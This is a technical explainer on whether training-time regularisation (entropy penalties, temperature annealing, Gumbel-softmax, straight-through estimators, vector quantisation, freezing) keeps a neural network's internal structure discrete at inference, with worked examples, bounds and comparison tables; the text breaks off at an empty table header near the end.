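# Whether training-time regularisation keeps a neural network's internal structure discrete at inference

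## What it means for a network to be discrete, and where the gap arises

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. It is built in layers, and the output of one layer becomes the input of the next. In most networks the parameters and the values that pass between layers are real numbers. A network has discrete structure when some of its internal values or choices come from a finite set, such as the values 0 and 1, a set of 16 logic gates, or a fixed list of vectors called a codebook.

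Researchers who want discrete structure often train a continuous approximation of it. They add regularisation, which here broadly means any pressure that favours discrete values without forcing them, such as a penalty, gradually sharpened choices or random noise. Whether the trained network is still discrete on new inputs depends on which parts were meant to be discrete and which version of the network people run.

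### How a network computes and learns

A forward pass is one run of a network on an input. An inference pass is a forward pass made after training, when the parameters no longer change. During training, a loss function measures how wrong each output is as a single number. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Gradient descent repeatedly moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

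Gradient descent needs a loss that responds to small changes, but a hard choice does not respond to them. Suppose a network scores several options and takes the one with the highest score (an argmax). A small change in a score usually leaves the winner the same, while a larger change can make the output jump. Niculae, Corro and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks*, reduce the problem to a binary choice that is 1 when a score s is positive and 0 when s is negative. The derivative of the choice with respect to s is zero everywhere except at s = 0, where the output jumps. Gradient descent therefore gets no signal through this component and never updates the parameters that produce the score.

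The usual remedy is softmax, a function that turns scores z₁, z₂, … into positive weights that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The number τ is the temperature. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 gives the top option a weight of 0.98, and raising it to 10 makes the three weights nearly equal. The network then uses the weighted average of the options, which changes smoothly with the scores and so has a useful gradient.

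As the temperature falls towards zero, softmax approaches argmax. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) used this fact in *The Concrete Distribution* to train networks with a soft, noisy version of each discrete choice, then evaluate them with discrete choices. But softmax's outputs are always strictly positive, as Niculae and colleagues point out, so no set of scores puts a weight of exactly 1 on one option.

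### Why people want discrete internals

One reason to want discrete networks is that people can read them. The transformer is the architecture behind large language models, and its attention layers let each position in a sequence draw information from other positions. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) constrains it so that each trained network can be converted into a Python program. A programmer can then set breakpoints in it and trace an error to its source, as with any other code.

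Discrete internals also make some exact checks possible. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained such networks to count how often each value occurs in a sequence, then tested them on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. A perfect score on such a test would show that a model is correct on every input in that domain, but not that it is correct on longer sequences.

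When there are too many inputs to list, a solver can sometimes check a property for all of them. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) translates trained networks of logic gates into Boolean formulas and uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The solver looks for two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity but get different classifications, at least one of them with high confidence. If it proves that the formula has no solution, no such pair exists among all possible inputs. The networks were small, with three layers of 50 to 300 gates and data with 7 to 16 features, but the solver still exceeded the eight-hour limit on some of the larger ones for a German credit dataset.

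Speed is a separate motive. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) wanted networks that run as plain logic operations, and in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* they report classifying more than a million images of handwritten digits per second on one processor core. A user who only wants speed needs the network to stay accurate once its gates are made discrete. An auditor needs more, because the readable program and the solver's proof describe the discrete version and apply to a soft network only to the extent that the two compute the same thing.

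### A neuron that is part AND, part OR

The networks of Petersen and colleagues are a simple example of how the training and inference versions of a network differ. Each neuron takes two inputs, a and b, and learns which of the 16 Boolean functions of two bits to compute. To make this trainable, Petersen and colleagues replaced each function with a formula that also accepts fractions. AND becomes ab, the probability that two independent events both happen, and OR becomes a + b − ab. During training, the neuron outputs a softmax-weighted average of all 16 formulas. After training, the function with the largest weight replaces the average.

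A neuron might end training with weight 0.6 on AND, 0.4 on OR and almost none on the other 14 gates. Its soft output would then be about 0.6ab + 0.4(a + b − ab), while its hard output would be that of AND alone.

| Input (a, b) | AND | OR | Soft output | Hard output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

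On input (1, 0), the mixture gives 0.4 and the hard choice gives 0. On (0, 0) and (1, 1), the two agree exactly. If a and b were equal throughout the test data, we would find no difference between the soft and hard neuron until some later input where a and b differed.

A difference of 0.4 per neuron can change the network's prediction. These networks score each class by summing the outputs of a group of neurons. Suppose ten neurons like this one feed the score of class A, and each receives one 1 and one 0. The soft score for A is then 4 and the hard score is 0. If class B scores 3 in both versions, the soft network predicts A and the hard network predicts B.

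Training can favour such a mixture because it can achieve a lower loss than any single gate. Suppose the correct output on (1, 0) is 1 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest, because of information this neuron does not receive. An output of 0.4 then has an average squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for a constant 0 and 0.60 for a constant 1. *Align Forward, Adapt Backward* (Kim, 2026) calls this hedging, where the soft network lowers its loss by spreading weight over several options, none of which has to do well alone. The hard network then has to use just one of them.

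Kim also splits the resulting loss of accuracy into two parts. The selection gap comes from replacing the mixture with its top gate. The computation gap comes from evaluating that gate as a Boolean function instead of by its formula. The computation gap is zero for inputs of exactly 0 and 1, because the formulas match the truth tables there. The whole difference in the table above is therefore due to the selection gap.

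### Which version people run

People sometimes deploy the soft network and call it discrete because its values are close to discrete ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested such a description on small two-layer transformers they trained to predict closing brackets in nested sequences. Earlier researchers had found that transformers trained on this task learn "virtually hard" attention in the last layer, with almost all the weight on the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues replaced the soft attention in that layer with a strict choice of the highest-scoring position and compared the two versions. The strict version closely matched the soft one on every test set except the one with deeper nesting than the training data, where it did slightly better. Anyone relying on the hard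 description would therefore have slightly underestimated the soft network's errors on deeper nesting.

In other cases people first harden the network by replacing every mixture with its highest-weighted option. They then run the hard network, or a program extracted from it, and assume that it behaves as the soft network did in training. Petersen and colleagues had some grounds for this assumption, since most of their neurons settled on one gate and the gap on the handwritten digits was below 0.1%. Lee and colleagues score the soft model, the hard model and the extracted program separately rather than assume that they behave the same.

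If the soft network is the one in use, hardening does not affect how well the system works, but people may wrongly describe it as discrete. That description is accurate when the hard network is in use, though the system may then perform worse than the network its developers trained.

A third arrangement, which Kim calls forward alignment, avoids the switch by making hard choices in the forward pass during training and using a soft substitute only in the backward pass. The circuits in *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) are trained this way, so they perform exactly the same computation in training as at inference.

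### Parameters and activations

Some discrete choices are fixed in the network's parameters, and others depend on the input. In a logic-gate network, the parameters determine each neuron's choice of gate, and they don't change after training. A neuron with weight 0.99 on AND has that weight for every input, so checking the weights once is enough to tell how close to discrete they are.

An activation is a value that the network computes from a particular input, so it can't be predicted from the weights alone. Attention is the standard example. Niculae and colleagues describe it as a softened lookup. A strict lookup would compare a query with a list of keys and return the value stored under the best match, whereas attention returns a softmax-weighted average of all the values. If the best match outscores every other key by 5, at a temperature of 1, it gets a weight of about 0.94 against 10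 other keys, which looks close to a hard choice, but only about 0.13 against 1,000. The longer input lowers the weight even though the parameters are the same, whereas a strict lookup would return the same value in both cases.

Transformer Programs contain both kinds of choice. Parameters fixed after training determine which variable an attention head reads and which keys match which queries. The position the head selects depends on the input. Friedman and colleagues relax both kinds of choice during training and harden them with argmax afterwards, so attention choices in the hard network are discrete on every input.

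A near-discrete parameter still does not guarantee a near-discrete result. If the neuron with weight 0.99 on AND has its remaining 0.01 on OR, it outputs 0.01 on (1, 0), where the hard version outputs 0. That difference is negligible for one neuron, but a thousand such neurons feeding the same class score would add 10 to it. In practice, such differences can also partly cancel, as Kim notes, so the total needs to be measured on the whole network.

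### Three claims behind one word

Calling a network discrete can mean that its values are discrete, that its behaviour persists after hardening, or that a discrete description explains what it does. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

The easiest claim to check, at least for parameters, is that the values are discrete, but one still has to specify which values are meant. In the programs that Lee and colleagues study, for instance, the final step that picks the answer keeps real-valued weights even after hardening.

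A claim that a network's behaviour survives hardening is a claim about the discretisation gap, the change in loss or accuracy when the hard network replaces the soft one. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) measures it as the absolute difference in accuracy. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) subtracts the soft network's expected loss from the hard network's, so the gap is negative when hardening lowers the loss. Both measures are averages and can hide changes in individual answers. If hardening corrects five answers in a hundred and spoils five others, the accuracy gap is zero even though ten answers have changed. A small gap also does not mean that the hard network is a good one. Gerlach distinguishes the discretisation gap from the discrete optimality gap, the distance between the hard network and the best discrete network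 that the same architecture allows, and proves that the latter can stay large even when every gate puts almost all its weight on one option.

The hardest claim to support is that the discrete description explains the network's behaviour. If the deployed network is soft, its hardened version is a stand-in, and matching outputs do not prove that the two work the same way. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that readable proxy models in general may contain circuits that the original lacks, because two networks can give the same output using different internal algorithms.

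If the deployed network is hard, a correctly extracted program describes its computation, but people may still not understand the program. One obstacle is spare capacity. *Weights to Code* (2026), which extracts programs from a discrete transformer, found several parts of a network doing the same job, each adding lines to the program. Regularisation cut the code for one parity task from 85 lines to 42. Lee and colleagues found a more serious limit with programs that should list the values in a sequence from most to least frequent. They could trace particular wrong answers through the code step by step, but they did not recover the full ranking algorithm.

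## How networks are pushed or forced towards discrete values

Training methods for discrete networks differ mainly in whether they only push soft values towards discrete ones or make hard choices in the forward pass from the start.

*Distance-aware Quantization* (Kim, Lee and Ham, 2021) describes problems with two approaches to quantization, which rounds a network's numbers to a few levels to save computation. Using soft rounding in training and true rounding at inference causes a "quantizer gap", while using true rounding in training with a substitute gradient causes a "gradient mismatch".

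### Penalties on undecided values

A penalty is an extra term in the loss. For a choice with softmax weights p₁, p₂, …, a common penalty is the entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is highest when all the weights are equal and reaches zero only when one weight is 1. A neuron with weights of 0.6 on AND and 0.4 on OR has an entropy of 0.67 (using natural logarithms), and one with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.06. Training minimises the task loss plus λH, where H is the entropy and λ is a number the developer picks. The forward pass still mixes all the options during training, and at inference an argmax replaces the mixture with the option that has the largest weight.

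Entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread across the options, regardless of which option has the most. The penalty therefore strengthens whichever option is ahead, even early in training, when its lead may be accidental. Some developers start by rewarding entropy instead, to keep the weights spread out. *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026), which trains networks to select building blocks for Boolean functions, shows that this reward has to be reduced during training. When the reward's coefficient was fixed at 0.1, it dominated the loss and the weights stayed spread across the options.

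For a single value x between 0 and 1, the penalty λx(1 − x) has a similar effect. It is zero at 0 and 1 and highest at 0.5. For the earlier example of a neuron whose correct output is 1 in 40% of cases, the average squared error is (x − 0.4)² + 0.24, so the best output without a penalty is 0.4. A penalty with λ = 0.5 moves the best output only to 0.3. At λ = 0.8, the best output is exactly 0, the better of the two discrete answers.

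A weak penalty can leave values between 0 and 1, but a strong one can make gradient descent settle on the worse discrete value. When λ is above 1.2, gradient descent can end at either 0 or 1, depending on where it starts. With λ = 2, any starting value above 0.6 ends at 1, the worse answer.

These figures assume that training clips x to the range from 0 to 1. Many networks instead compute x with a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns any score s into a number between 0 and 1. Then x can approach 0 or 1 but never reach either, so a threshold has to round it at inference.

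### Gates that can reach exactly zero

L0 regularisation penalises the number of parameters that are not zero. Because a count has no useful gradient, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, multiply each parameter by a random gate z and penalise the probability that the gate is above zero. They call the gate's distribution "hard concrete". In the forward pass during training, with their example settings, they compute:

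s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, log α is a learned score and β is a temperature. The second line stretches s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then cuts off everything below 0 or above 1. With log α = 0 and β = 0.5, about half the draws are exactly 0 or 1 and the rest are fractions. The penalty for each gate is λ times the probability that z is above zero:

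P(z > 0) = sigmoid(log α − β log(0.1/1.1))

At inference, the gate has no noise:

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2 · sigmoid(log α) − 0.1))

This sets the gate to exactly 0 when log α is below about −2.4 and exactly 1 when it is above about 2.4. In between, the gate is a fraction, such as 0.5 at log α = 0. The method can therefore remove connections completely, but it does not guarantee that every remaining gate is 1. The parameters behind the open gates also remain real-valued. Louizos and colleagues mention sparse gradients as another drawback, since a gate receives no gradient from the task loss on draws where the cut-off applies.

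### Lowering the temperature

Temperature annealing starts with a high softmax temperature τ and lowers it during training. The forward pass computes a mixture that gradually approaches a single option, and an argmax selects that option at inference.

Annealing also changes the gradient. For two options whose scores differ by d, the weight p of the leading option changes with d at the rate p(1 − p)/τ. If d = 1, lowering the temperature τ from 1 to 0.1 reduces this rate from 0.20 to about 0.0005. If the scores are tied, the same reduction in τ raises the rate from 0.25 to 2.5. A low temperature therefore nearly stops learning where one option is ahead and can make it unstable where the options are close. If the temperature falls too early, the network may be unable to reverse a poor choice.

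Kim and colleagues found the same problem in soft rounding, where gradients "vanish or explode" as the function gets sharper. They therefore choose the sharpness separately for each input, making the function sharper near the midpoint between two levels, where soft and true rounding differ most, and gentler elsewhere. After rescaling, the forward pass in training gives the same output as true rounding, so they can close the quantiser gap without a sharp function for every input.

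### Gumbel-softmax and the interior of the simplex

The noisy softmax of Maddison and colleagues, which other researchers proposed at the same time under the name Gumbel-softmax, makes each forward pass resemble a random draw of one option. For options with positive learned numbers α₁, α₂, …, it computes:

Xₖ = exp((log αₖ + Gₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log αⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

Each Gₖ is random noise equal to −log(−log Uₖ), where Uₖ is uniform between 0 and 1. With this noise, option k has the largest value of log αₖ + Gₖ with probability αₖ/Σⱼαⱼ, so if the α values are 2, 0.5 and 1, an argmax selects the three options 57%, 14% and 29% of the time. At inference, a random discrete choice or an argmax replaces the soft vector X.

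The drawback is a biased gradient. Its average over many draws equals the gradient of the soft network's loss, which differs from the gradient of the discrete network's loss.

Maddison and colleagues also warn that training may not favour discrete values. The possible weight vectors for n options form a simplex, whose corners are the n pure choices and whose interior contains mixtures of all of them. If the temperature is too high, the soft vector can settle on a precise point in the interior and carry much more than the log₂ n bits that a choice among n options can carry (three bits for eight options). Later layers can come to rely on the extra information, so training may favour the interior over the corners. Hardening then removes that information, which may leave "a large integrality gap", meaning that the discrete network performs much worse than the soft one.

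The hidden units were meant to be −1 or 1 in networks that predicted the bottom half of a handwritten digit from its top half. Over a range of temperatures, the units instead took real values between the two, and the discrete network had a higher loss than the soft one.

Maddison and colleagues prove that the distribution has no peak in the interior when τ is at most 1/(n − 1). This limit is 1/3 for four options and 1/7 for eight, but the best temperatures in their experiments were higher, at 1 and 2/3. A distribution with no interior peak can still produce values that are far from discrete. With two equally likely options and τ = 1, which is within the limit, X is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. They conclude that developers have to find the right temperature by experiment.

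### Noise that blurs intermediate values

Semantic hashing, which Salakhutdinov and Hinton described in 2009, trains a network to give documents short binary codes. It adds Gaussian noise to each score before applying a sigmoid, so only values near 0 or 1 remain reliable.

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used the same idea for agents that learn to send each other messages. Their discretise/regularise unit turns a score m into a message in one of two ways:

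Training: message = sigmoid(m + noise)

Inference: message = 1 if m > 0, otherwise 0

In most of the experiments, the noise has a standard deviation of 2. When the score m is 0.5, noise of one standard deviation in either direction moves the message between 0.18 and 0.92, so the message carries little information. When m is 6, the same noise moves it only between 0.98 and 0.9997. A sender can therefore transmit information reliably by producing scores far from zero.

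In a task based on a riddle about prisoners and a light switch, Foerster and colleagues found that messages formed two separate groups with noise and stayed near the middle without it. They estimate that when the noise has a standard deviation above 2, the receiver can reliably distinguish only two values, or one bit. Less noise was enough in tasks where sending more than one bit would not increase the reward.

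The noise encourages discrete messages but does not guarantee them. On an unfamiliar input, the sender may produce m = 0.1, which without noise gives 0.52 under the training rule but 1 at inference. The effect also depends on the amount of noise. Maddison and colleagues point out that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 can produce a large peak in the middle of the range. For m = 0, a standard deviation of 2 gives two peaks, near 0.02 and 0.98.

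Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* that random noise is distributed differently from the errors that hardening causes, so a network trained to tolerate the noise may not tolerate those errors.

### Hard choices with a substitute gradient

A straight-through estimator makes the hard choice in the forward pass during training. Shah, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator*, set out the general procedure. The network computes a vector of scores l and selects an option, either by argmax or by random sampling. It represents the selection as a one-hot vector z, which has a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and later layers use only z. The backward pass then replaces the missing derivative of the hard choice with that of a smooth function F:

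∂L/∂l ≈ (∂F/∂l)ᵀ ∂L/∂z

The simplest version uses F(l) = l, which passes the gradient back unchanged. Another uses F(l) = softmax(l/τ), and straight-through Gumbel-softmax adds Gumbel noise to the scores l before taking the softmax. At inference, the network usually takes the argmax.

Developers can use discrete values to make a model smaller. For example, *Learning K-way D-dimensional Discrete Codes for Compact Embedding Representations* (Chen, Min and Sun, 2018) replaces each word's own long vector in a language model with a short code, such as 5-1-3-7 for "cat" and 5-1-3-9 for "dog". Each position in a code holds one of K symbols, and each symbol has a learned vector.

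Chen and colleagues first used a softmax at each position, so that the network received a weighted average of the K vectors. They planned to lower the temperature during training and added an entropy penalty to make the weights sharper without a carefully tuned schedule. But training still used soft codes, while inference used only discrete ones, a discrepancy they called "undesirable". To remove it, they added a straight-through step:

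code = stop_gradient(hard − soft) + soft

In the forward pass, the two soft terms cancel and leave the hard code. The stop_gradient function makes the backward pass treat the part in brackets as a constant, so the gradient goes through the soft term outside the brackets. Chen and colleagues describe this as using a temperature near zero in the forward pass and a higher one in the backward pass.

The step made the codes the same in training and at inference, but they were still hard to learn, and training on the task alone could lead to poor codes. Chen and colleagues therefore also trained the vectors built from the codes to match ordinary continuous word vectors.

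#### Bias

The substitute gradient is biased because the estimator treats the sampled choice as if it changed one-for-one with the probabilities (*Beyond ReinMax*, 2026). According to *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), the bias is small when the later computation is nearly linear and can be large otherwise, because the estimator treats a random discrete value as if it were its average.

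In a small example, the straight-through estimator leads training to the wrong solution. Suppose z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the loss is (z − 0.4)². The average loss is 0.16 + 0.2p, so its true slope is 0.2 and the best p is 0. The straight-through estimator instead uses the slope of the loss at the sampled z, which is 1.2 when z = 1 and −0.8 when z = 0. These slopes average 2p − 0.8, which is zero at p = 0.4, so training settles there, with z = 1 in 40% of passes. The average z is then 0.4, the value a soft network would choose, even though z is 0 or 1 in every forward pass.

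A lower temperature τ does not always help. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, proves that the bias of straight-through Gumbel-softmax need not disappear as τ approaches zero. The proof covers cases where the most likely option has a probability below 1 and the loss still has a sizeable gradient there.

#### Unused options and early lock-in

The temperature in the backward pass also determines which options can be trained. If it is low, the leading option gets a strong gradient and the others get almost none, so some may never be used. Shah and colleagues call these unused options "dead categories". If it is high, every option gets a weak gradient.

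Shah and colleagues therefore use separate temperatures for the forward and backward passes. They tested this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and reconstructs the image from it. The code had four positions with eight options each. With separate temperatures, the network effectively used about 7.9 of the eight options, while the standard straight-through methods left many unused.

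Hard choices can also lock in too early. In *Differentiable Logic Synthesis*, straight-through Gumbel-softmax settled early on a poor set of building blocks and stayed at 88.5% accuracy. Soft choices with a falling temperature reached 100% by step 100. So did ReinMax, a more accurate variant of the straight-through estimator, so not every estimator of this kind has the problem.

#### Random choices in training

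A network may select its values differently in training and inference even if they are discrete in both. In *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation*, Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues (2023) combined Foerster and colleagues' noisy messages with a straight-through estimator. In training, the message is 1 if m + noise is above zero and 0 otherwise, and the gradient comes from the noisy sigmoid. At inference, no noise is added.

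The receiver therefore gets bits from the start, but some of them differ from those the sender would produce without noise. With m = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, the noise turns a 1 into a 0 about 40% of the time. Still, Vanneste and colleagues compared five methods, and this was the only one that did not fail in any of their test environments.

### Codebooks and the largest activations

Vector quantisation replaces a continuous vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. The network computes a vector v, finds the closest entry e and passes only e to later layers. It does this both in training and at inference. Since the choice of the nearest entry has no useful gradient, the backward pass copies the gradient at e straight to v. The usual loss has two further terms:

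loss = task loss + ‖sg(v) − e‖² + β‖v − sg(e)‖²

sg is short for stop_gradient, and the double bars denote distance. The middle term moves the codebook entry towards v. The last term, called the commitment loss, keeps v close to the entry.

The lookup makes the output discrete, even though the commitment loss resembles regularisation towards discrete values. If v is far from every codebook entry on a new input, later layers still receive an exact entry, though perhaps a poor match. The commitment loss mainly helps training, because the copied gradient is a better approximation when v and e are close. Besides the bias from copying the gradient, the main drawback is that some entries go unused. An entry that is never the nearest one gets no gradient, so it stays where it is.

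Another option is to keep only the k largest activations in a layer and set the rest to zero. With k = 2, the activations 3.1, 0.2, 2.7 and −1.0 become 3.1, 0, 2.7 and 0. The same rule applies during training and inference, and the gradient passes through the selected values as usual.

Top-k selection makes the set of active units discrete, but not their values. The number of possible sets is finite, but a selected unit can still be 3.1 on one input and 3.2 on another. Treating each unit as a concept that is either present or absent therefore ignores its magnitude, which later layers also receive. Units that never enter the top k get no gradient from the task loss and can remain unused.

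### Freezing choices during training

Developers can also harden a network one layer at a time while later layers are still learning. Wang and colleagues do this in logic-gate networks that classify images. They track a running average of the entropy of the gate choices in each layer. When the average for the first layer stops changing, they fix every neuron in that layer to its top gate choice, stop training the layer, and move on to the next. Later layers then receive actual 0s and 1s during training and can adapt to them.

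Freezing starts with the early convolutional layers, which apply the same small operations across an image, because these settle first. The final layers stay soft until the end of training and need hardening afterwards. The rule freezes a neuron once its entropy stops changing, even if that entropy is not close to zero, so a frozen neuron can still be a mixture.

A poor choice cannot be corrected after it is frozen, so Wang and colleagues first try different candidates for each neuron. Each neuron has 16 candidates, each a gate and a pair of inputs. Once the neuron's entropy settles, they check the weights. If one candidate has at least 95% of the weight, they replace the other 15 with new ones. If none has more than 40%, they replace all 16.

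Gerlach instead bases the decision on how freezing a gate is likely to affect the loss. For a neuron with soft output a and hard output a′, the score is:

score = average of (∂loss/∂a) × (a′ − a)

If the soft output is 0.4, the hard output is 0 and the slope of the loss is 0.5, the score is −0.2, which means freezing the gate should lower the loss. The method freezes a gate when a running average of this score stays negative for several checks in a row. The score is estimated from the current slope, so it is most reliable when the hard and soft outputs are close.

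A much simpler rule is to freeze every gate at once and keep training the parameters that aren't frozen. Gerlach found that this gave about the same final accuracy, which suggests that training with discrete values matters more than the exact order of freezing.

### Which methods are discrete by construction

An argmax or threshold can make most of these networks discrete at inference. The table shows whether each method also guarantees discrete values during training.

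| Method | Forward pass in training | Forward pass at inference | Discrete values in training | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy penalty | Weighted mixture | Argmax | Only encouraged | Can strengthen an accidental early lead |
| x(1 − x) penalty | Value between 0 and 1 | Threshold | Only encouraged | Too weak leaves soft values; too strong locks in choices |
| L0 with hard-concrete gates | Random gate, sometimes exactly 0 or 1 | Gate without noise, possibly a fraction | Only encouraged | Sparse gradients; open gates leave real-valued parameters |
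| Temperature annealing | Mixture that gets sharper | Argmax | Only encouraged | Vanishing or unstable gradients; early lock-in |
| Gumbel-softmax | Noisy mixture | Random discrete choice or argmax | Only encouraged | Biased gradient for the discrete network; possible integrality gap |
| Noisy sigmoid | Noisy value between 0 and 1 | Threshold | Only encouraged | Noise may not resemble hardening errors |
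| Straight-through estimator | Hard choice, by argmax or sampling | Usually argmax | By construction | Biased gradient; unused options; early lock-in |
| Vector quantisation | Nearest codebook entry | Nearest codebook entry | By construction | Biased gradient; unused entries |
| k largest activations | k real values, the rest 0 | The same | By construction for which units are active, not for their values | Unused units |
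| Progressive freezing | Hard for frozen choices, soft for the rest | Argmax for any choices still soft | By construction once frozen | Frozen choices cannot change |

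## What can be proved about the gap

A penalty lowers an average. During training, gradient descent reduces the typical distance between soft values and discrete ones, taken over the training inputs. Markov's inequality limits how many inputs can be far from that average. If D is never negative, then for any threshold t:

P(D ≥ t) ≤ (average of D)/t

If an activation's distance from the nearer of 0 and 1 averages 0.001 over all inputs, then the distance can be 0.1 or more on at most 0.001/0.1 = 1% of inputs. The average alone gives no better limit, because an activation that is exactly 0 or 1 on 99% of inputs and 0.1 away on the rest has the same average.

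The x(1 − x) penalty also limits the average distance. At distance d from the nearer of 0 and 1, the penalty is d(1 − d), which is at least d/2 because d is never more than 0.5. An average penalty of 0.0005 therefore guarantees an average distance of at most 0.001.

This limit applies to one activation at a time. In a layer of 100 activations, each could be 0.1 away from a discrete value on a different 1% of inputs, and then no input would give a fully discrete layer.

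The limit also applies only to the distribution used to compute the average. If some inputs are up to 50 times as common in new data, the average distance can rise to 0.05, and half of all inputs can be 0.1 or more away. For inputs that never occurred in training, the training average gives no limit.

A soft activation usually changes continuously with the input, so it can't be discrete everywhere if it takes values near both 0 and 1. If it is 0.01 on one image and 0.99 on another, it must pass through 0.5 at some point as we gradually blend the first image into the second. Training can narrow that transition or move it away from the data, but only a discontinuous step, such as a threshold, removes it.

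### Penalties on parameters

More can be proved about parameters, because they keep the same value on every input. *Sharp-Peak Functions for Exactly Penalizing Binary Integer Programming* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies penalties that are zero at 0 and 1 and rise or fall with a slope of at least some constant c everywhere in between. An example is the tent-shaped function 1 − |2x − 1|, for which c = 2.

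Suppose training minimises the loss plus μ times this penalty, with every x kept between 0 and 1. Training can settle at a fractional value only if the slope of the loss exactly cancels the slope of the penalty. If μ exceeds the steepest slope of the loss divided by c, the loss is never steep enough to do this. Every point where training can settle is then binary, and the best of these points is also the best binary solution.

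In the earlier example of a neuron whose correct output is 1 in 40% of cases, the average loss is (x − 0.4)² + 0.24. Its slope is at most 1.2, so any μ above 0.6 is enough. With μ = 0.7, gradient descent ends at 0 if it starts below 0.5 and at 1 if it starts above. The theorem guarantees a binary result, but whether it is the better of the two depends on the starting point, as with a strong x(1 − x) penalty.

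The x(1 − x) penalty does not meet the condition, because it is flat at its peak. Zhou and colleagues give a loss for which x = 1/2 remains a local minimum however strong this penalty is. One version of it is |x − 1/2|^1.5 divided by 1.5. With a penalty strength of 10, however, gradient descent converges to 1/2 only if it starts within 0.0025 of that point. The example also depends on the loss having unlimited curvature at 1/2. If the curvature has an upper limit, a strong enough x(1 − x) penalty leaves no local minimum strictly between 0 and 1.

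*Relax and penalize* (2023) proves that, for problems that mix binary and continuous variables, the relaxed problem has the same global minimisers as the original if the smooth penalty is strong enough. But gradient descent on a neural network may stop at a local minimum instead.

Neither result covers activations. The proofs assume that each penalised number can change independently of the others, whereas a network computes its activations on all inputs from the same parameters. Changing a parameter to make an activation more discrete on one input may make it less discrete on another. The theorems also don't apply directly to softmax weights, which can't reach 0 or 1.

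### The error from one choice

Kim bounds the selection gap, the error from replacing a mixture with its top option. Let gᵢ be the output of option i, wᵢ its weight, and * the option with the largest weight. The weights add up to 1, so the difference between the soft and hard outputs is:

soft − hard = Σ wᵢ(gᵢ − g\*), summed over every option except \*

None of the differences in brackets can be larger than the largest one, and the weights in the sum add up to 1 − w\*. Therefore:

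|soft − hard| ≤ (1 − w\*) × max |gᵢ − g\*|

For the neuron with weight 0.6 on AND and 0.4 on OR, the bound is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The error on the input (1, 0) equals this bound, so the bound can't be improved in general. At a weight of 0.99, the error is at most 0.01.

Kim also calculates how far ahead the top score must be to reach a given weight. If K − 1 other options have equal scores and the temperature is 1, a weight of 1 − ε needs a lead of:

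log((1 − ε)(K − 1)/ε)

With 16 gates, a weight of 0.6 requires a score lead of about 3.1, a weight of 0.99 about 7.3 and a weight of 0.999 about 9.6. Each further tenfold reduction in the weight left to the other gates adds only about 2.3 to the required lead.

The gate weights in a logic-gate network don't depend on the input, so checking w\* once bounds the error of choosing a single gate for every input. Attention weights do change with the input, so we have to calculate the bound again each time.

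### What a hard forward pass guarantees

If training uses argmax in the forward pass, the effective weight w\* is 1 and the bound is zero. This holds for any data. It also holds at any temperature of the substitute gradient, because dividing all scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest.

Random selection, as in straight-through Gumbel-softmax, weakens this guarantee. The neuron with weights of 0.6 for AND and 0.4 for OR would use OR in 40% of training passes but always use AND at inference. For the input (1, 0), its average training output is 0.4 and its inference output is 0. Kim shows that this average gap disappears only as the probability of the top option approaches 1.

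Even with no selection gap, the computation gap between a gate's soft formula and its Boolean function can be large when the inputs are fractions. If both inputs are 0.6, the soft AND outputs 0.36, but the Boolean version rounds each input to 1 and outputs 1. When both inputs are just above 0.5, the soft output is about 0.25 and the gap is about 0.75, the largest possible for AND.

For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, Kim calculates an average error of 0.25 for a gate that outputs one of its inputs unchanged and about 0.22 for AND or OR. Kim's figure of 0.167 for XOR seems to be a mistake, since the same calculation gives 0.375. The error is much smaller for images of handwritten digits, where 91% of pixels are below 0.1 or above 0.9.

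Kim calls the computation gap irreducible, meaning that no method of choosing gates can change it. But developers can remove it by turning the inputs into 0s and 1s before training. If the inputs are binary and each neuron uses one gate, every later value is also binary, so the gap is zero throughout the network.

### How small errors grow with depth

Suppose a network is a tree of AND gates, each with its full weight on AND, so it has no selection gap. Each gate multiplies its two inputs. If every input to the tree is 0.99, which looks almost discrete, the output after seven layers is the product of 2⁷ = 128 inputs, which is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 0.28.

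| Layers | Number of inputs | Soft output | Output if we round the inputs first |
|---|---|---|---|
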